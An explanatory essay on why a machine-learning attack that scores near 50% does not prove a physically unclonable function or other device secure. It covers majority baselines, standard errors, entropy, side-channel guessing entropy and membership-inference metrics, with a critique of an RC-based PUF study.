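# What a failed machine-learning attack says about a system's security

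## What a failed attack is asked to prove

In a machine-learning attack on hardware, an attacker tries to learn a device's secret behaviour by recording how it responds to various inputs, training a model on the record, and checking whether the model can predict responses it has not seen. Designers also run such attacks on their own devices, and often conclude that a device is secure when the models do no better than guessing. Acharya, Patel and colleagues (2026) drew that conclusion about a circuit of resistors and capacitors in *Design and Development of an ML/DL Attack Resistance of RC-Based PUF*. The inference is weak because a model can also fail for reasons unrelated to the device.

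### The devices under attack

Much of the evidence concerns physically unclonable functions (PUFs), which are circuits or devices whose responses depend on random manufacturing differences. Two chips of the same design, from the same production line, still differ in ways the manufacturer cannot control. For example, a wire may be a little slower in one and a transistor a little faster in the other. A PUF uses these differences to turn an input, called a challenge, into output bits, called a response. Together they form a challenge-response pair (CRP). Ferens, Dushku and Kosta (2025), in *Modeling of Physical Unclonable Functions (PUF)*, compare the result to a human fingerprint.

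The main use is authentication. The owner of a device first records some of its CRPs and stores them securely. To check later that a device in the field is the genuine one, the owner sends it a recorded challenge and compares its answer with the recorded response. The comparison has to tolerate some errors, because temperature, supply voltage and ageing make responses slightly unreliable. A counterfeit lacks the original's manufacturing differences, so it should get about half the bits wrong. Much of the appeal for cheap devices is that no secret key is kept in permanent memory, where a thief could read it.

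The scheme needs so many challenges that nobody can copy the PUF by listing every response. A PUF with 64-bit challenges has 2⁶⁴ of them, about 18 billion billion. Researchers call such a device a strong PUF. A weak PUF has only a few challenges and usually keeps its responses inside the chip, so modelling attacks seldom apply to it. But a strong PUF with a few hundred components cannot have 2⁶⁴ independent responses. Its responses are correlated, and a model may be able to learn the correlation from a small sample.

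In a modelling attack, the attacker trains a model on observed CRPs to predict the responses to new challenges. Rührmair and Sölter, in *PUF Modeling Attacks*, divide the work into two steps. The attacker first writes down a function, with unknown parameters, that describes how this type of PUF turns challenges into responses. A learner, meaning a training algorithm together with the kind of model it can output, then searches for parameter values that fit the data. The values need not match those in the physical chip, as long as they give nearly the same responses. A good model is effectively a software copy that the attacker can duplicate and use to impersonate the device.

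The standard example is the arbiter PUF. Two signals start together and race through a chain of n stages. Each stage takes one challenge bit: at 0 the signals carry straight on, at 1 they swap tracks. At the end a small circuit, the arbiter, registers which track delivered its signal first and outputs one bit. The delays add up along the way, so the final time gap Δ between the two tracks is a weighted sum. *APUF-SNG* (2026) gives the usual model:

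Δ = w₁Φ₁ + w₂Φ₂ + … + wₙΦₙ + wₙ₊₁

Φᵢ = (1 − 2cᵢ)(1 − 2cᵢ₊₁) ⋯ (1 − 2cₙ)

response = sign(Δ)

Here the c's are the challenge bits. The w's come from manufacturing and differ from chip to chip, and the last one covers an imbalance at the arbiter. Each factor 1 − 2c is +1 for a straight stage and −1 for a swap, so Φᵢ is +1 if the signals swap an even number of times from stage i onward and −1 if an odd number. The sign flips with each swap because a swap turns a lead on one track into a lead on the other. With three stages and the challenge 0, 1, 1, for example, the gap is w₁ + w₂ − w₃ + w₄.

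A 64-stage arbiter PUF therefore has only 65 unknown numbers behind its 2⁶⁴ responses. The problem is also easy for an attacker who knows the formula. In terms of the Φ's, a flat boundary separates the challenges that give one response from those that give the other, and many simple learners can find one. In *PUF Modeling Attacks on Simulated and Silicon Data*, Rührmair, Sölter and colleagues trained a model on 2,555 simulated CRPs from such a PUF. After 0.13 seconds of computation, it predicted unseen responses with 99% accuracy.

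To make prediction harder, designers run k arbiter PUFs side by side on the same challenge and combine their outputs by exclusive-or (XOR), which gives 1 when an odd number of the outputs are 1. If one writes bit 0 as +1 and bit 1 as −1, XOR becomes multiplication, and the XOR arbiter PUF has the formula

response = sign(Δ₁) · sign(Δ₂) ⋯ sign(Δₖ) = sign(Δ₁ · Δ₂ ⋯ Δₖ)

where each Δ has its own weights. The number of unknowns grows only to k(n + 1). But the boundary in terms of the Φ's is no longer flat, and the learner has to recover k sets of weights from a single bit that mixes them all.

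Besides challenges and responses, attackers can use physical by-products of a device's operation, such as its power draw, timing or electromagnetic radiation, in what is called a side-channel attack. Attackers can also use a PUF's errors. If the same challenge sometimes gives 0 and sometimes 1, the race must be close, so repeated measurements reveal something about the size of Δ as well as its sign. *Efficient Power and Timing Side Channels* reports that PUF-based identification was hoped to resist side channels better because it involves no key that the device processes bit by bit, but that later tests sometimes disappointed these hopes.

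### How an experiment produces a score

Researchers start a modelling experiment by dividing the collected CRPs into a training set and a test set. The learner adjusts its parameters on the training set, and the researchers then measure its accuracy on the test set. *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks* (Fei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives 80% for training and 20% for testing as a typical split. The sets are kept separate because a flexible model can overfit, which means it fits the peculiarities of its training examples, including noise, without learning anything that carries over to new ones. In the extreme case, a lookup table that stores every training CRP scores 100% on those CRPs and no better than chance on all others.

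Many experiments need a third portion of the data, the validation set. Researchers usually try several models or settings and keep the best. If they choose by test score, the winner's score is likely to be too high, because part of its lead is luck. They therefore choose by validation score and keep the test set for the end. Rührmair and colleagues faced this problem with evolution strategies, a method that improves a population of candidate solutions over many generations. An attacker who makes many random runs needs extra CRPs to tell which run went best, and the researchers counted these as part of the data the attack used.

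The resulting accuracy has to be compared with the chance level, which is the accuracy an attack can reach without learning anything about how the output depends on the input. For a single response bit that is 0 as often as 1, chance is 50%. In their survey of the literature, Ferens and colleagues count accuracy above 90% as a successful attack and around 50% as a failed one, with partial successes in between.

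A failed attack also has to be read against a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, can observe and can query, and what resources they have. *How to Generate Cryptographically Strong Sequences of Pseudo-Random Bits* (Blum and Micali, 1984) illustrates this with a coin that is already spinning in the air when the bets are placed. Whether a bettor can beat chance depends on their resources. A bettor with a pocket calculator wins half the time, while one with a powerful computer that photographs the coin and calculates its speed and momentum might win 51% of the time.

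The customary threat model for strong PUFs, as Rührmair and colleagues describe it, lets the attacker eavesdrop on responses and also get physical access to the device. Fei and colleagues define a narrower attacker, who receives a set of CRPs but has no physical access. A PUF may well be secure against the second attacker but not the first, so the claim that it "resists machine learning" does not specify which attacker it resists.

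### What a success settles and a failure does not

Suppose a designer trains five learners, say logistic regression, a support vector machine, a random forest and two neural networks, and all five score about 50% on the test set. The security claim is that no attacker within the threat model can predict responses noticeably better than chance. That claim covers every algorithm such an attacker could run, including those nobody has invented yet, but the experiment tested only five, each with particular settings and a particular amount of data.

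A security claim covers every attack within its threat model, so one successful attack of that kind refutes it, however many others failed before. A failed attack doesn't settle the claim, but it may be evidence for it, depending on how likely the attack was to succeed against a weak device. An attack outside the threat model doesn't refute the claim even if it succeeds, so an attacker who probes signals inside the chip has not refuted a claim about eavesdroppers.

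Fei and colleagues write, "The absence of known successful attacks does not imply true security." They also give a reason to be especially cautious about new designs. Researchers have spent years refining attacks on arbiter and XOR arbiter PUFs, and those attacks may not transfer to a new architecture, which then appears more secure only because nobody has yet built an attack to fit it. If that is right, a failed attack is least informative about new designs, whose designers most want to cite one.

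Nobody can run every possible algorithm, so by this standard no experiment could prove that a device is secure. Cryptographers faced the same difficulty in the early 1980s and responded by changing what they tried to show.

### The full claim, as cryptographers state it

Their problem concerned pseudo-random generators, programs that stretch a short random seed into a long string of random-looking bits. People traditionally judged a generator by running a list of statistical tests on its output. The linear congruential generator, which computes each number from the previous one, x, as ax + b mod n, produces well-mixed numbers when the constants are well chosen. But Blum and Micali cite a proof by Plumstead that an observer can infer the sequence even without knowing a, b or n. Stanford University's *Pseudo-Random Number Generators* describes a variant that outputs only the lowest bit of each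 number, and an attacker can efficiently recover its seed from a short stretch of output. So passing a fixed list of tests did not show that a generator would resist an attack that was not on the list.

Blum and Micali proposed the next-bit test instead. A predictor sees the first i bits of the output and guesses the next one. The generator passes if, for every efficient predictor and every position i,

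Pr[guess = bit i + 1] < 1/2 + ε

where "efficient" means that the computing effort grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the seed, and ε shrinks faster than one over any such polynomial. The word that matters is "every".

Yao (1982) proved in *Theory and Applications of Trapdoor Functions (Extended Abstract)* that a generator that passes the next-bit test passes all efficient statistical tests. The proof assumes the opposite, that some efficient test can tell the generator's m-bit strings from truly random ones with an advantage of ε. Replacing the bits of a random string with the generator's, one at a time from the front, produces the generator's string in m steps. The advantage builds up over these steps, so at least one of them contributes ε/m or more. At that step the test is sensitive to a single bit given the bits before it, and one can convert that sensitivity into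 a prediction of the bit.

Running predictors against a generator cannot prove that no efficient predictor exists. Blum and Micali instead proved that any efficient predictor for their generator would yield an efficient method of computing discrete logarithms. Their security claim therefore depends on an explicit assumption that computing discrete logarithms is hard, as mathematicians believed.

A PUF answers challenges instead of emitting a stream of bits, so the closest test in cryptography is one for functions. In *How to Construct Random Functions*, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali (1983) let the attacker query a function at chosen inputs and then pick a new input as an "exam". The attacker receives either the function's value at that input or a random string, and has to say which it is. The function passes if no efficient attacker does noticeably better than random guessing. The epigraph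 of the 1986 journal version comes from Alan Turing, who had set up a small program on a Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another. Much like a PUF designer, Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the program's answers to untried values.

Five failed learners do not meet these definitions, both because there are only five and because they may be weaker than the attackers the definitions consider. The predictor in the next-bit test knows how the generator works and lacks only the seed, whereas a learner that gets raw CRPs may have no information about the circuit. Goldreich and colleagues' attacker also chooses the challenge it is examined on, while PUF experiments commonly test on random challenges. Test accuracy is an average over those challenges, so it can hide a few whose responses are easy to predict. Suppose a PUF gave perfectly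 predictable responses to one recognisable challenge in a thousand and random responses to the rest. An attacker who chose a predictable challenge would always get the response right, yet the best possible test accuracy would be 50.05%.

### Four explanations of a score at chance

Ferens and colleagues say that successful modelling depends on an accurate model of the PUF, a suitable learning algorithm and enough training data. If any of these is seriously lacking, accuracy can stay at chance even when the device is weak. A score of 50% could therefore mean that the device is hard to model, or that the PUF model, the algorithm or the amount of data was inadequate, and more than one of these can be true at once.

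The attack may have failed because there is no pattern to find, or none that an attacker permitted by the threat model could find. Only this explanation supports the security claim. It is a real possibility for some designs. Rührmair and Sölter mention PUFs with very high information content, whose CRPs are all independent, so known responses carry no information about unknown ones.

An attack may fail because the learner could not find a pattern that was there. In a feed-forward arbiter PUF, the outcome of the race partway along the chain sets the challenge bit of a later stage. Logistic regression needs a differentiable model, and the natural models of this circuit are not differentiable, so it cannot attack the circuit in general. Evolution strategies don't need a differentiable model, and with 50,000 simulated challenge-response pairs they reached 99% accuracy on a 128-bit version with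 eight feed-forward loops. A researcher who had tried only logistic regression could have reported the same device as resistant.

An attack may fail because the attacker lacked data or knowledge. Rührmair and colleagues used 80,000 CRPs to reach 99% accuracy on a simulated 64-stage XOR arbiter PUF with five chains, about thirty times as many as for a single chain. They also knew the circuit well enough to write down its formula. Someone with a few thousand CRPs and no formula might have failed.

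The experiment may also have been faulty. If an indexing error pairs each response with an unrelated challenge, every learner will score about 50%, even on a plain arbiter PUF, which normally takes a fraction of a second to model.

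## Is the score really at chance?

In Acharya and colleagues' circuit, a capacitor charges through a resistor at a rate that depends on the exact values of both components, so the voltage at a given moment varies from one copy of the circuit to the next. In *Optimized RC-PUF Design for IoT Security*, Acharya, Sharma and Roy (2025) measured the voltage in an earlier version of the design with a converter that outputs 12-bit numbers, and found that the fifth bit worked best as a response. That bit differed between devices about half the time, and repeated measurements agreed more than 90% of the time. The 2026 version takes 32-bit challenges, gives 32-bit responses and can change its configuration in use.

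For each configuration, the researchers collected 80,000 CRPs and used 70% for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing. They trained five learners, including an ordinary neural network and a decision tree, which sorts challenges by a series of yes-or-no questions. A random forest combines the predictions of many such trees. XGBoost adds trees one at a time, so that each corrects the errors of those before it, and a gradient-boosted neural network does the same with small networks. All five predicted the training responses with 100% accuracy. On unseen challenges, they predicted between 50.06% and 53.27% of the bits correctly, and none ever got all 32 bits of a response right.

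Acharya and colleagues call the 53.27% score statistically insignificant. They conclude that the PUF strongly resists modelling attacks because "advanced algorithms fail to reproduce accurate responses". However, the gap between training and test scores suggests that the learners memorised their examples. The researchers also did not try the same learners on a PUF known to be weak. A simpler problem is that guessing would not score 50% on these data.

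### What guessing would score

The response bits in the study averaged 0.5501, so about 55% of them were 1. Always answering 1, whatever the challenge, would be right about that often, and all five trained models did worse.

The majority baseline is the score from always giving the most common answer. With two possible answers, it equals 50% only if both are equally common, which is why *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) gives 0.5 as the accuracy of random prediction "for balanced binary PUFs". *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) lists the lack of baselines and the use of performance measures that ignore imbalanced data among the field's pitfalls.

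The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion drawn from a result. *Evaluating the Feasibility of Inferring Dietary Behavior Change Receptivity from Egocentric Images* (2026) describes a model that uses photographs of the places where people eat to predict their answers, on a scale of one to five, to questions about changing their diet. On one question the model was right 30.0% of the time, compared with 22.5% for random answers and 39.3% for the majority baseline, which always gives the most common answer. In *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026), which concerns the classification of statements to investors, the majority baseline was 54.9%, almost the same as for the resistor-capacitor PUF. The paper describes a model that scores below this baseline as less useful, in expectation, than always giving the most common answer.

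For the PUF, 55% is also the lowest the majority baseline could be. Each response has 32 bits, and the average of 0.5501 may hide differences between positions. If half the positions were 1 in 65% of responses and the other half were 1 in 45%, the average would still be 55%, but a guesser who always answered 1 for the first half and 0 for the second would be right 60% of the time without looking at the challenge. An attacker can work out the best constant answer for each position from the training set, so the baseline for a multi-bit response should use those answers.

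It may seem odd that a trained model can do worse than a constant answer. Suppose a model answers 1 a fraction q of the time, and whether it does so has nothing to do with the true response. It is right when both are 1 and when both are 0, so its expected accuracy is

accuracy = 0.55q + 0.45(1 − q) = 0.45 + 0.10q

A model that always answers 1 scores 55%, and one that answers 1 half the time scores 50%. One that answers 1 as often as the device does (q = 0.55) scores 50.5%. *Performance of models for monitoring sustainable development goals from remote sensing* (2026) uses this last kind of guessing as its benchmark and calculates the score by summing the squared share of each answer, here 0.55² + 0.45². With two answers in a ratio of nine to one, the same sum gives 82%, so even a high accuracy can be no better than guessing.

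A decision tree that has memorised its training set should guess in roughly this way. For a new challenge, the tree returns the response of some training challenge that ended up on the same branch. If the two responses are unrelated, the tree predicts 1 about 55% of the time and scores about 50.5%. The tree in the study scored 50.06%. A random forest takes a vote among many trees, so it predicts the more common response more often than a single tree does, and its score should drift up towards 55% even if it has learned nothing about the challenges. The forest in the study scored 52.08%.

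### How far luck can move a score

A test set is a sample, so the measured accuracy differs somewhat from the accuracy the model would have over all challenges. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which deals with tests of language models, gives the formula for answers that are simply right or wrong:

standard error = √(a(1 − a) / n)

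where a is the accuracy and n the number of independent answers. About 95% of the time, the measured accuracy lies within two standard errors of the true one.

Ten percent of 80,000 CRPs is 8,000 responses, or 256,000 bits. With an accuracy near 0.5, the standard error is √(0.25 / 256,000), which is about 0.1 percentage points, so a score of 53.27% is 33 standard errors above 50%.

That calculation treats all 256,000 bits as independent, which may overstate how much evidence they provide. The 32 bits of a response come from the same challenge, so a model that gets one right may be more likely to get the others right. Miller describes the same problem in reading tests that ask several questions about one passage. A clustered standard error accounts for the correlation between answers within a group. On one popular reading test, it was about three times as large as the simple standard error.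 In the extreme case, where all the answers in a group are right or wrong together, each group counts as a single observation.

For the PUF, this extreme case leaves 8,000 observations and a standard error of about 0.56 points. The best score, 53.27%, is still 5.8 standard errors above 50%, which luck would produce less than once in a hundred million tries. The extreme case is also unrealistic here, because if the bits of each response had been right or wrong together, about half of all responses would have matched completely, and none did. Both calculations assume that the 8,000 responses are independent, which could fail if, for example, the circuit warmed up during the measurements. But a modest correction for that would still leave the score too far above 50% to attribute to chance.

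The table gives the figures for all five models. The last column uses the formula for a model that ignores the challenge to show how often such a model would have to answer 1 to get the same score.

| Learner | Test accuracy | Standard errors above 50%, counting bits | Standard errors above 50%, counting responses | Share of 1s that gives this score without learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 51.05% | 10.6 | 1.9 | 60% |
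| Gradient-boosted neural network | 53.27% | 33.1 | 5.8 | 83% |
| Decision tree | 50.06% | 0.6 | 0.1 | 51% |
| Random forest | 52.08% | 21.0 | 3.7 | 71% |
| XGBoost | 50.97% | 9.8 | 1.7 | 60% |

So a model's score can differ significantly from 50% even if the model has learned nothing about the challenges. A significance test only checks whether the data are compatible with a particular value, and 50% is the wrong value for a device that produces more 1s than 0s. A model that leans towards 1 will reliably beat 50% on such a device, and a larger test set will only make the result more significant. The best model scores 1.74 points below the majority baseline, a gap of more than three standard errors even if each response is counted only once.

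One can also measure the chance level instead of calculating it. In *Advancing EEG-based assessment of consciousness and cognition in prolonged disorders of consciousness*, a classifier sorts brain recordings into two classes. The paper notes that the theoretical chance level is 50%, but that the number of trials, the distribution of the labels and correlations over time can all shift the actual level. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels 100 times and repeated all the training and testing each time. The 100 scores show what the method achieves when there is nothing to learn. For a PUF, one would reassign whole 32-bit responses to randomly chosen challenges and train the models again. This preserves the bias of each bit position but removes any dependence on the challenge.

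The same checks can show that a score below 50% may not be at chance. *InterPUF* (2026) describes a PUF-based scheme for authenticating the parts of a multi-chip package. The researchers trained logistic regression on 8,000 simulated CRPs, measured 46.7% accuracy on 3,000 unseen ones, and called this no better than random guessing. With 3,000 single-bit responses, the standard error is 0.9 points, so 46.7% is 3.6 standard errors below 50%. If the responses are balanced, as the paper reports, luck would produce a deviation of that size about once in 3,000 tries. An attacker whose model is reliably wrong can reverse its answers, which here would give 53.3% accuracy. For this reason, *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* defines the attacker's advantage as the distance from 0.5 in either direction.

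The attack on InterPUF may still have failed. The researchers also report an AUC of 0.4899. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen challenge whose response is 1 than to one whose response is 0. It is 0.5 for a model that has learned nothing, however unbalanced the responses are, and with 3,000 test examples 0.4899 is only about one standard error away. The two figures are hard to reconcile. The cause might be an imbalance in the particular test set, a mistake in the code or rare bad luck, and a second run on new challenges would help to identify it.

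### Why no response matched exactly

Acharya and colleagues also cite the absence of exact matches as evidence. But predicting all 32 bits correctly is hard even for a good model. If a model predicts each bit with 80% accuracy and its errors are independent, the probability of a complete match is 0.8³², or about 0.08%. Such a model would have reproduced only about six of the 8,000 test responses.

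At 70% accuracy per bit, the probability of a match falls to about 0.001%, and the expected number of matches in the test set is less than 0.1. A model that had learned a lot about the device would therefore most likely have scored zero too. If the errors are independent, a score of zero is evidence against an accuracy of 80% or more, but the bit-by-bit scores had already ruled that out far more clearly.

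Exact matching is also stricter than authentication requires, because even the genuine device gets some bits wrong. Acharya, Sharma and Roy report a range of bit reliability for the earlier version, with 90% at the low end. If each bit came out the same 90% of the time and the errors were independent, the device would repeat a whole 32-bit response only about 3% of the time. It would be more useful to count how many of an attack's predicted responses are close enough to pass as genuine.

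### What entropy does and doesn't measure

The study's remaining argument concerns entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a response bit that is 1 with probability p, it is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a bit that never changes. Acharya and colleagues found values close to 1 and inferred that each bit is "statistically independent and unpredictable".

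Entropy is an insensitive measure of bias because its curve is almost flat near the top. A bit that is 1 with probability 0.55 has an entropy of 0.993, which rounds to 1, although an attacker can guess it correctly 55% of the time. At 60%, the entropy is still 0.97. Cryptographers often prefer min-entropy, which depends only on the probability of the best guess. For the 55% bit, it is −log₂ 0.55, or 0.86, which makes the bias easier to see. The entropy of single bits also can't show that they are independent. If a device tossed one fair coin and copied the result into all 32 positions, every position would have an entropy of 1, but anyone who saw one bit would know the rest.

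More importantly, this entropy describes the responses on their own, while an attacker also knows the challenge. For example, a device might output 1 if the challenge contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Half of all challenges contain an odd number, so the response has exactly 1 bit of entropy, but anyone who knows the rule can predict every response. For a modelling attack, the relevant uncertainty is what remains once the attacker knows the challenge and has seen some other CRPs.

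Dumoulin, Rao and Devroye (2024), in *On the Response Entropy of APUFs*, calculated how this uncertainty shrinks for the arbiter PUF. Before the attacker has seen anything, each response of an ideal arbiter PUF has an entropy of exactly 1 bit, because across all the devices a factory might produce, half would answer 1. Then the attacker learns one CRP. The probability that a second challenge gives the same response is

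P = 1/2 + (1/π) arcsin(2s/n − 1)

where n is the number of stages and s, which runs from 0 to n, measures how many of the Φ's the two challenges share. If they share about half, P is 1/2 and the known response is no help. For a PUF with five stages, the challenges 00000 and 10000 differ only in Φ₁, and they give the same response on about 80% of devices. The challenges 00000 and 00001 differ in all five of the Φ's that depend on the challenge and agree on only about 20% of devices, which is just as useful, since the attacker can predict the opposite.

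Attackers collect thousands of CRPs, but even one lets them predict a 32-stage arbiter PUF's response to a second challenge with 54.65% accuracy, averaged over all second challenges. The entropy falls only from 1 to 0.99. For 128 stages, the accuracy is 52.26% and the entropy 0.998. Fei and colleagues saw the same effect when they simulated a million PUFs. The responses to 1,000 challenges showed no average bias until the researchers fixed the response to one other challenge, after which many were biased toward 0 or 1.

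Acharya and colleagues describe the relation between challenge and response as "non-deterministic and unlearnable". If the responses were random each time, no model could learn them, but the genuine device would also fail its owner's check. A physically unclonable function (PUF) must give responses that its owner can reproduce and nobody else can predict. Measuring the entropy of the responses can't distinguish such a device from one that outputs noise.

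A model that ignored the challenges would have to answer 1 about 83% of the time to match the gradient-boosted network's score of 53.27%, and its answers would have an entropy of only 0.67. The researchers report that the predicted responses, like the true ones, had an entropy close to 1. If that holds for this network, a general bias toward 1 cannot explain its score. The network may have learned that different bit positions have different biases, or it may have learned a weak relationship between challenge and response. Its accuracy and the share of 1s in its answers at each bit position would help to distinguish these possibilities.

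Batteries of randomness tests have similar limits. Acharya, Sharma and Roy ran the earlier version's output through SP 800-22, a set of 15 tests from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and read pass rates of 95–98% as confirming "strong unpredictability". In the document that defines the tests, NIST (2010) warns that "statistical testing cannot serve as a substitute for cryptanalysis", the study of how a system works and how someone might break it. Saarinen (2022), in *SP 800-22 and GM/T 0005-2012 Tests*, argues that even the weakest pseudo-random generators pass easily, so the tests promote false confidence.

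### Bias that comes with the design

A preference for one answer can come from a PUF's design as well as from poor manufacturing. Wisiol and Pirnay (2020), in *XOR Arbiter PUFs have Systematic Response Bias*, showed that XOR arbiter PUFs with an even number of chains give biased responses even if every chain is unbiased. Designers had believed that an ideal XOR arbiter PUF, like an ideal arbiter PUF, had no bias.

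The formula for the arbiter PUF may explain why the number of chains matters. Every Φ contains the factor for the last challenge bit, so flipping that bit changes the sign of every Φ. In a perfectly unbiased chain, the constant term wₙ₊₁ is zero, so the flip also reverses the time gap and the response. The challenges therefore form pairs with opposite responses, and exactly half of all challenges give 1. With three chains, the flip reverses all three outputs, which changes the sign of their product, so the combined response is still balanced. With two chains, the two reversals cancel, so both challenges in a pair give the same response, and the number of pairs that give 0 need not equal the number that give 1.

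The remaining imbalance depends on how similar the two chains happen to be. If their weights resemble each other slightly, the chains agree on more than half of all challenges, and the XOR is 0 more often than 1. By a rough calculation, two chains of 64 stages with random weights typically have an imbalance of about four percentage points, so one device might give 54% zeros and the next 46%. Because the imbalance differs between devices and averages out over many of them, an experimenter has to calculate the majority baseline for the particular device under attack. Wisiol and Pirnay recommend using an odd number of chains whenever possible.

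Bias can also make an attack harder. Aghaie and Moradi (2021), in *Inconsistency of Simulation and Practice in Delay-based Strong PUFs*, studied the interpose PUF, in which the output of one XOR arbiter PUF becomes an extra challenge bit for a second one. Other researchers had broken even large versions in simulation by modelling the two parts in turn. Aghaie and Moradi built more than 1,000 instances on 100 reprogrammable chips, where small asymmetries in the wiring slightly biased the responses. The same attack failed to model even small versions of these, because the bias disturbed its logistic regression. Adjusting the learner made up for some of the loss.

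None of this shows that the resistor-capacitor PUF is weak. Always answering 1 scores 55% without any knowledge of how the circuit responds to a particular challenge, and a device whose responses were random except for a slight bias towards 1 could have produced much the same scores. So could an easily modelled device, if the learners were unsuited to it.

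## When a score barely above chance is still a break

A system can be seriously insecure even when an attack's average accuracy is near chance. An attacker may be able to combine many weak guesses about one secret into a strong one, or the attack may fail on most targets but succeed completely on a few.

### How weak guesses add up

Suppose a device holds one secret bit that never changes, and each time the device operates, an attacker can guess the bit with 51% accuracy. After 10,000 operations, the attacker chooses the value guessed most often. On average, 5,100 of the guesses are right, with a standard deviation of about 50. The majority is wrong only if fewer than 5,000 guesses are right, which is more than two standard deviations below the average and happens about 2% of the time. The attacker therefore recovers the bit about 98% of the time.

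If each guess is right with probability 1/2 + ε, then n guesses produce an average lead of εn over half, with a standard deviation of about √n/2. The lead is therefore 2ε√n standard deviations, and it takes about 1/ε² observations for the majority to be right 98% of the time. An advantage of a tenth of a percentage point needs a million observations. If each bit of a 128-bit key can be guessed with 51% accuracy, about 35,000 observations per bit would recover the whole key 99% of the time. This is one reason cryptographers only tolerate an ε that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial. If ε shrank more slowly, 1/ε² could stay within a polynomial bound, and an efficient attacker who could repeat the guess would still succeed.

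The calculation assumes that errors are independent from one observation to the next. Suppose 51% of devices hold a 1, and the attacker always guesses 1. This guess is also right 51% of the time, but repeating it 10,000 times on the same device adds no information. An accuracy of 51% is only dangerous in this way if each new observation adds evidence about the same secret.

### Many measurements of one key

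Side-channel attacks on encryption often meet this condition, because a chip uses the same key for many messages. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher, combines a byte of the message with a byte of the key and looks up the result in a fixed table. The chip's power draw during the lookup depends slightly on how many of the eight output bits are 1, called the Hamming weight. In a profiled attack, the attacker has a second chip of the same type with a known key, records its power draw or electromagnetic radiation during many encryptions, and trains a learner to estimate the Hamming weight from a recording.

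The classes are very unequal in size. Of the 256 possible bytes, 70 contain four 1s, but only one contains none and only one contains eight. A model that always answers "four" is right about 27% of the time. Picek, Heuser and colleagues (2019), in *The Curse of Class Imbalance and Conflicting Metrics with Machine Learning*, point out that such a model reveals nothing about the key. Even a correct "four" helps little, since it leaves an attacker who knows the message byte with 70 possible key bytes, while a weight of zero or eight leaves only one. Scoring models by accuracy therefore favors the answer that is least useful to an attacker.

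To find the key byte, the attacker gives each of the 256 candidates a score:

score(k) = log p₁(k) + log p₂(k) + … + log pₙ(k)

Each candidate k, together with the known message byte, implies a Hamming weight for each recording, and pᵢ(k) is the probability that the model assigns to that weight in recording i. The attacker picks the candidate with the highest score.

A model can reveal the key without getting a single class right if its probabilities are combined across recordings. Suppose the key candidates are A, B and C, and C is correct. The model gives the classes they imply probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first recording, and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 in the second. Its top choice is wrong both times, so its accuracy is 0%. But multiplying the probabilities, which is equivalent to adding their logarithms, gives C the highest score, 0.16, compared with 0.05 each for A and B. Picek and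 colleagues use a similar toy example to explain why low accuracy doesn't rule out a successful attack.

Evaluators use guessing entropy, which is the average position of the correct key in the attacker's ranking over repeated experiments. Despite the name, it is not an entropy in bits. With 256 candidates for a key byte, random ranking gives an average position of 128.5, and a guessing entropy of 1 means the attack always ranks the correct byte first.

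Picek and colleagues compared the two measures on recordings from three AES devices. One was a reprogrammable chip whose leakage depends on how many bits of a register change. That number has the same uneven distribution as the Hamming weight. The table shows four attacks on this chip, each trained on 10,000 recordings. The majority baseline for the test set was 27.0%.

| Attack | Accuracy | Recordings needed for a guessing entropy of 10 |
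|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 27.0% | 13,330 |
| Random forest | 26.0% | 16,620 |
| Random forest, rebalanced training data | 16.7% | 2,877 |
| Pooled template attack | 7.4% | 1,200 |

The two attacks with the lowest accuracy, the rebalanced forest and the template attack, needed by far the fewest recordings. The researchers rebalanced the forest's training data by interpolating between real examples of the rare classes to create extra ones. The template attack fits a bell curve to the recordings of each class and gives no preference to common classes. Both attacks often wrongly guess a rare class, which lowers their accuracy, but their probabilities contain more information about the key. The support vector machine appears to have chosen the most common class every time. It still narrowed down the key, presumably because its probabilities varied slightly between recordings.

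On a smartcard that inserts random delays to disrupt such attacks, rebalancing lowered a random forest's accuracy from 26.6% to 24.1% but cut the number of recordings needed from 13,490 to 1,619. On the third device, which was easy to attack anyway, rebalancing made little difference or did harm. The researchers also tried other standard machine-learning measures, including ones meant for imbalanced data, and found none that reliably predicted how well an attack would recover the key.

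Evaluators who report a failed side-channel attack should therefore include the number of recordings they used. An evaluator who stopped after 1,000 recordings would have seen all four attacks in the table miss the target. Such limits are common. *Strive to Fail* (Rezaeezade, 2026) describes how the laboratories that certify chips have to balance thoroughness against time, budget, data and computing power.

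Designers can try to stop attackers from accumulating evidence about a key across recordings by randomising the key for each operation. Picek (2025), in *A Deep Dive into Deep Learning-based Side-channel Analysis*, describes an attack on public-key software with this protection. The attacker first guesses the bits of many randomised keys, getting slightly more than half of them right, and trains a neural network on these unreliable labels. The network's predictions are more accurate than those labels, so the attacker can use them as labels for another round of training. If the leakage follows the same pattern in every recording, the network can learn that pattern even though the keys differ and the first labels are barely better than chance.

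### One average over many people

Accuracy can also mislead when each guess concerns a different person. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to learn whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If the model was trained on the records of patients with some disease, membership could reveal a diagnosis. Researchers also use these attacks to test how well a model protects its training data, so near-chance accuracy can look like evidence of privacy.

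*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) compares two imaginary attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, like the attack on a PUF with one predictable challenge in a thousand, but the first completely violates the privacy of some users while the second is practically useless.

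They therefore recommend measuring the share of members an attack finds (the true-positive rate) when it mislabels only a small share of non-members as members (the false-positive rate), such as 0.1%. The choice of measure changed which attacks looked dangerous. The researchers trained an image classifier on half of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten categories, and ran several attacks on it. A simple attack based on the model's loss, its error on a particular image, reached 59.4% accuracy but found 0.0% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Another attack reached only 53.5% accuracy but found 2.2% of members at the same false-positive rate.

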